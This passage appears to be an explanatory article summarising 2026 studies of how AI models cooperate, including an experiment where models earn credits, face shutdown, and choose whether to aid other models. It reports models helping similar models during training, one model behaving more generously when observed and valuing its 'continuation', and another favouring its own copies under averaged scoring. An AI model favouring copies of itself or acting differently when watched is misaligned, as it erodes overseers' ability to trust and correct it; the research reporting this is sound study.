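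The models tested in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) learned from human writing, but they don't cooperate the way people do. People usually give less as a public goods game goes on, but only one of the eleven models did so, and seven gave more by the end. The models that spent most on punishment also had the steepest falls in giving, which casts doubt on the idea that punishing cheats protects cooperation among AIs.

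### Would it help a stranger?

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) comes closest to testing what models value. It mentions recent incidents in which OpenAI's models helped similar models during training, often making themselves less successful. As with a worker bee, this apparent self-sacrifice doesn't reveal the motive. A model might care about the group, share its goals, or just find it easy to coordinate with copies of itself.

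To separate these explanations, Perrault and Wilder invented a world in which models earn credits by doing tasks and shut down if they can't pay for their own upkeep. A model had to choose between packages of work that affected both itself and another model. Perrault and Wilder varied who the other model was and whether future partners would learn of the choice. If a model is generous only when others will find out, it is probably protecting its reputation. The researchers also let models give up the kinds of work those models seemed to prefer. Unlike credits, pleasant work can't be saved and spent later, so giving it away is better evidence of concern for the other model.

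OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous when its choices were public. It also often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork". The two descriptions were otherwise the same, and in both, the other model shared Sol's entire history up to that point. Coordinating with either should have been equally easy, so Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol placed some value on the continuation's success for its own sake. A more cautious reading is that the word "continuation" prompted Sol to treat the other model as itself.

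Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, including models with different weights and no shared history. It gave their credits the same weight as its own and usually gave up the work it preferred, and its behaviour hardly changed when its choices became public. It was less willing to protect a model that spent spare credits on video games. When Perrault and Wilder told it that its score would be an average over many runs, it began to favour its own copies.

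Fable's behaviour is the best evidence here that an AI can help strangers without expecting anything in return. If it reflects a lasting value, a mind with no parents and no childhood in a group can acquire such a value through training. But the credits and shutdowns were fictional, and the model may have been playing a generous character. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing the scenario differently can change these models' behaviour dramatically. The strangers in the experiment were other AIs, so Fable never had to choose between its own survival and a human's.
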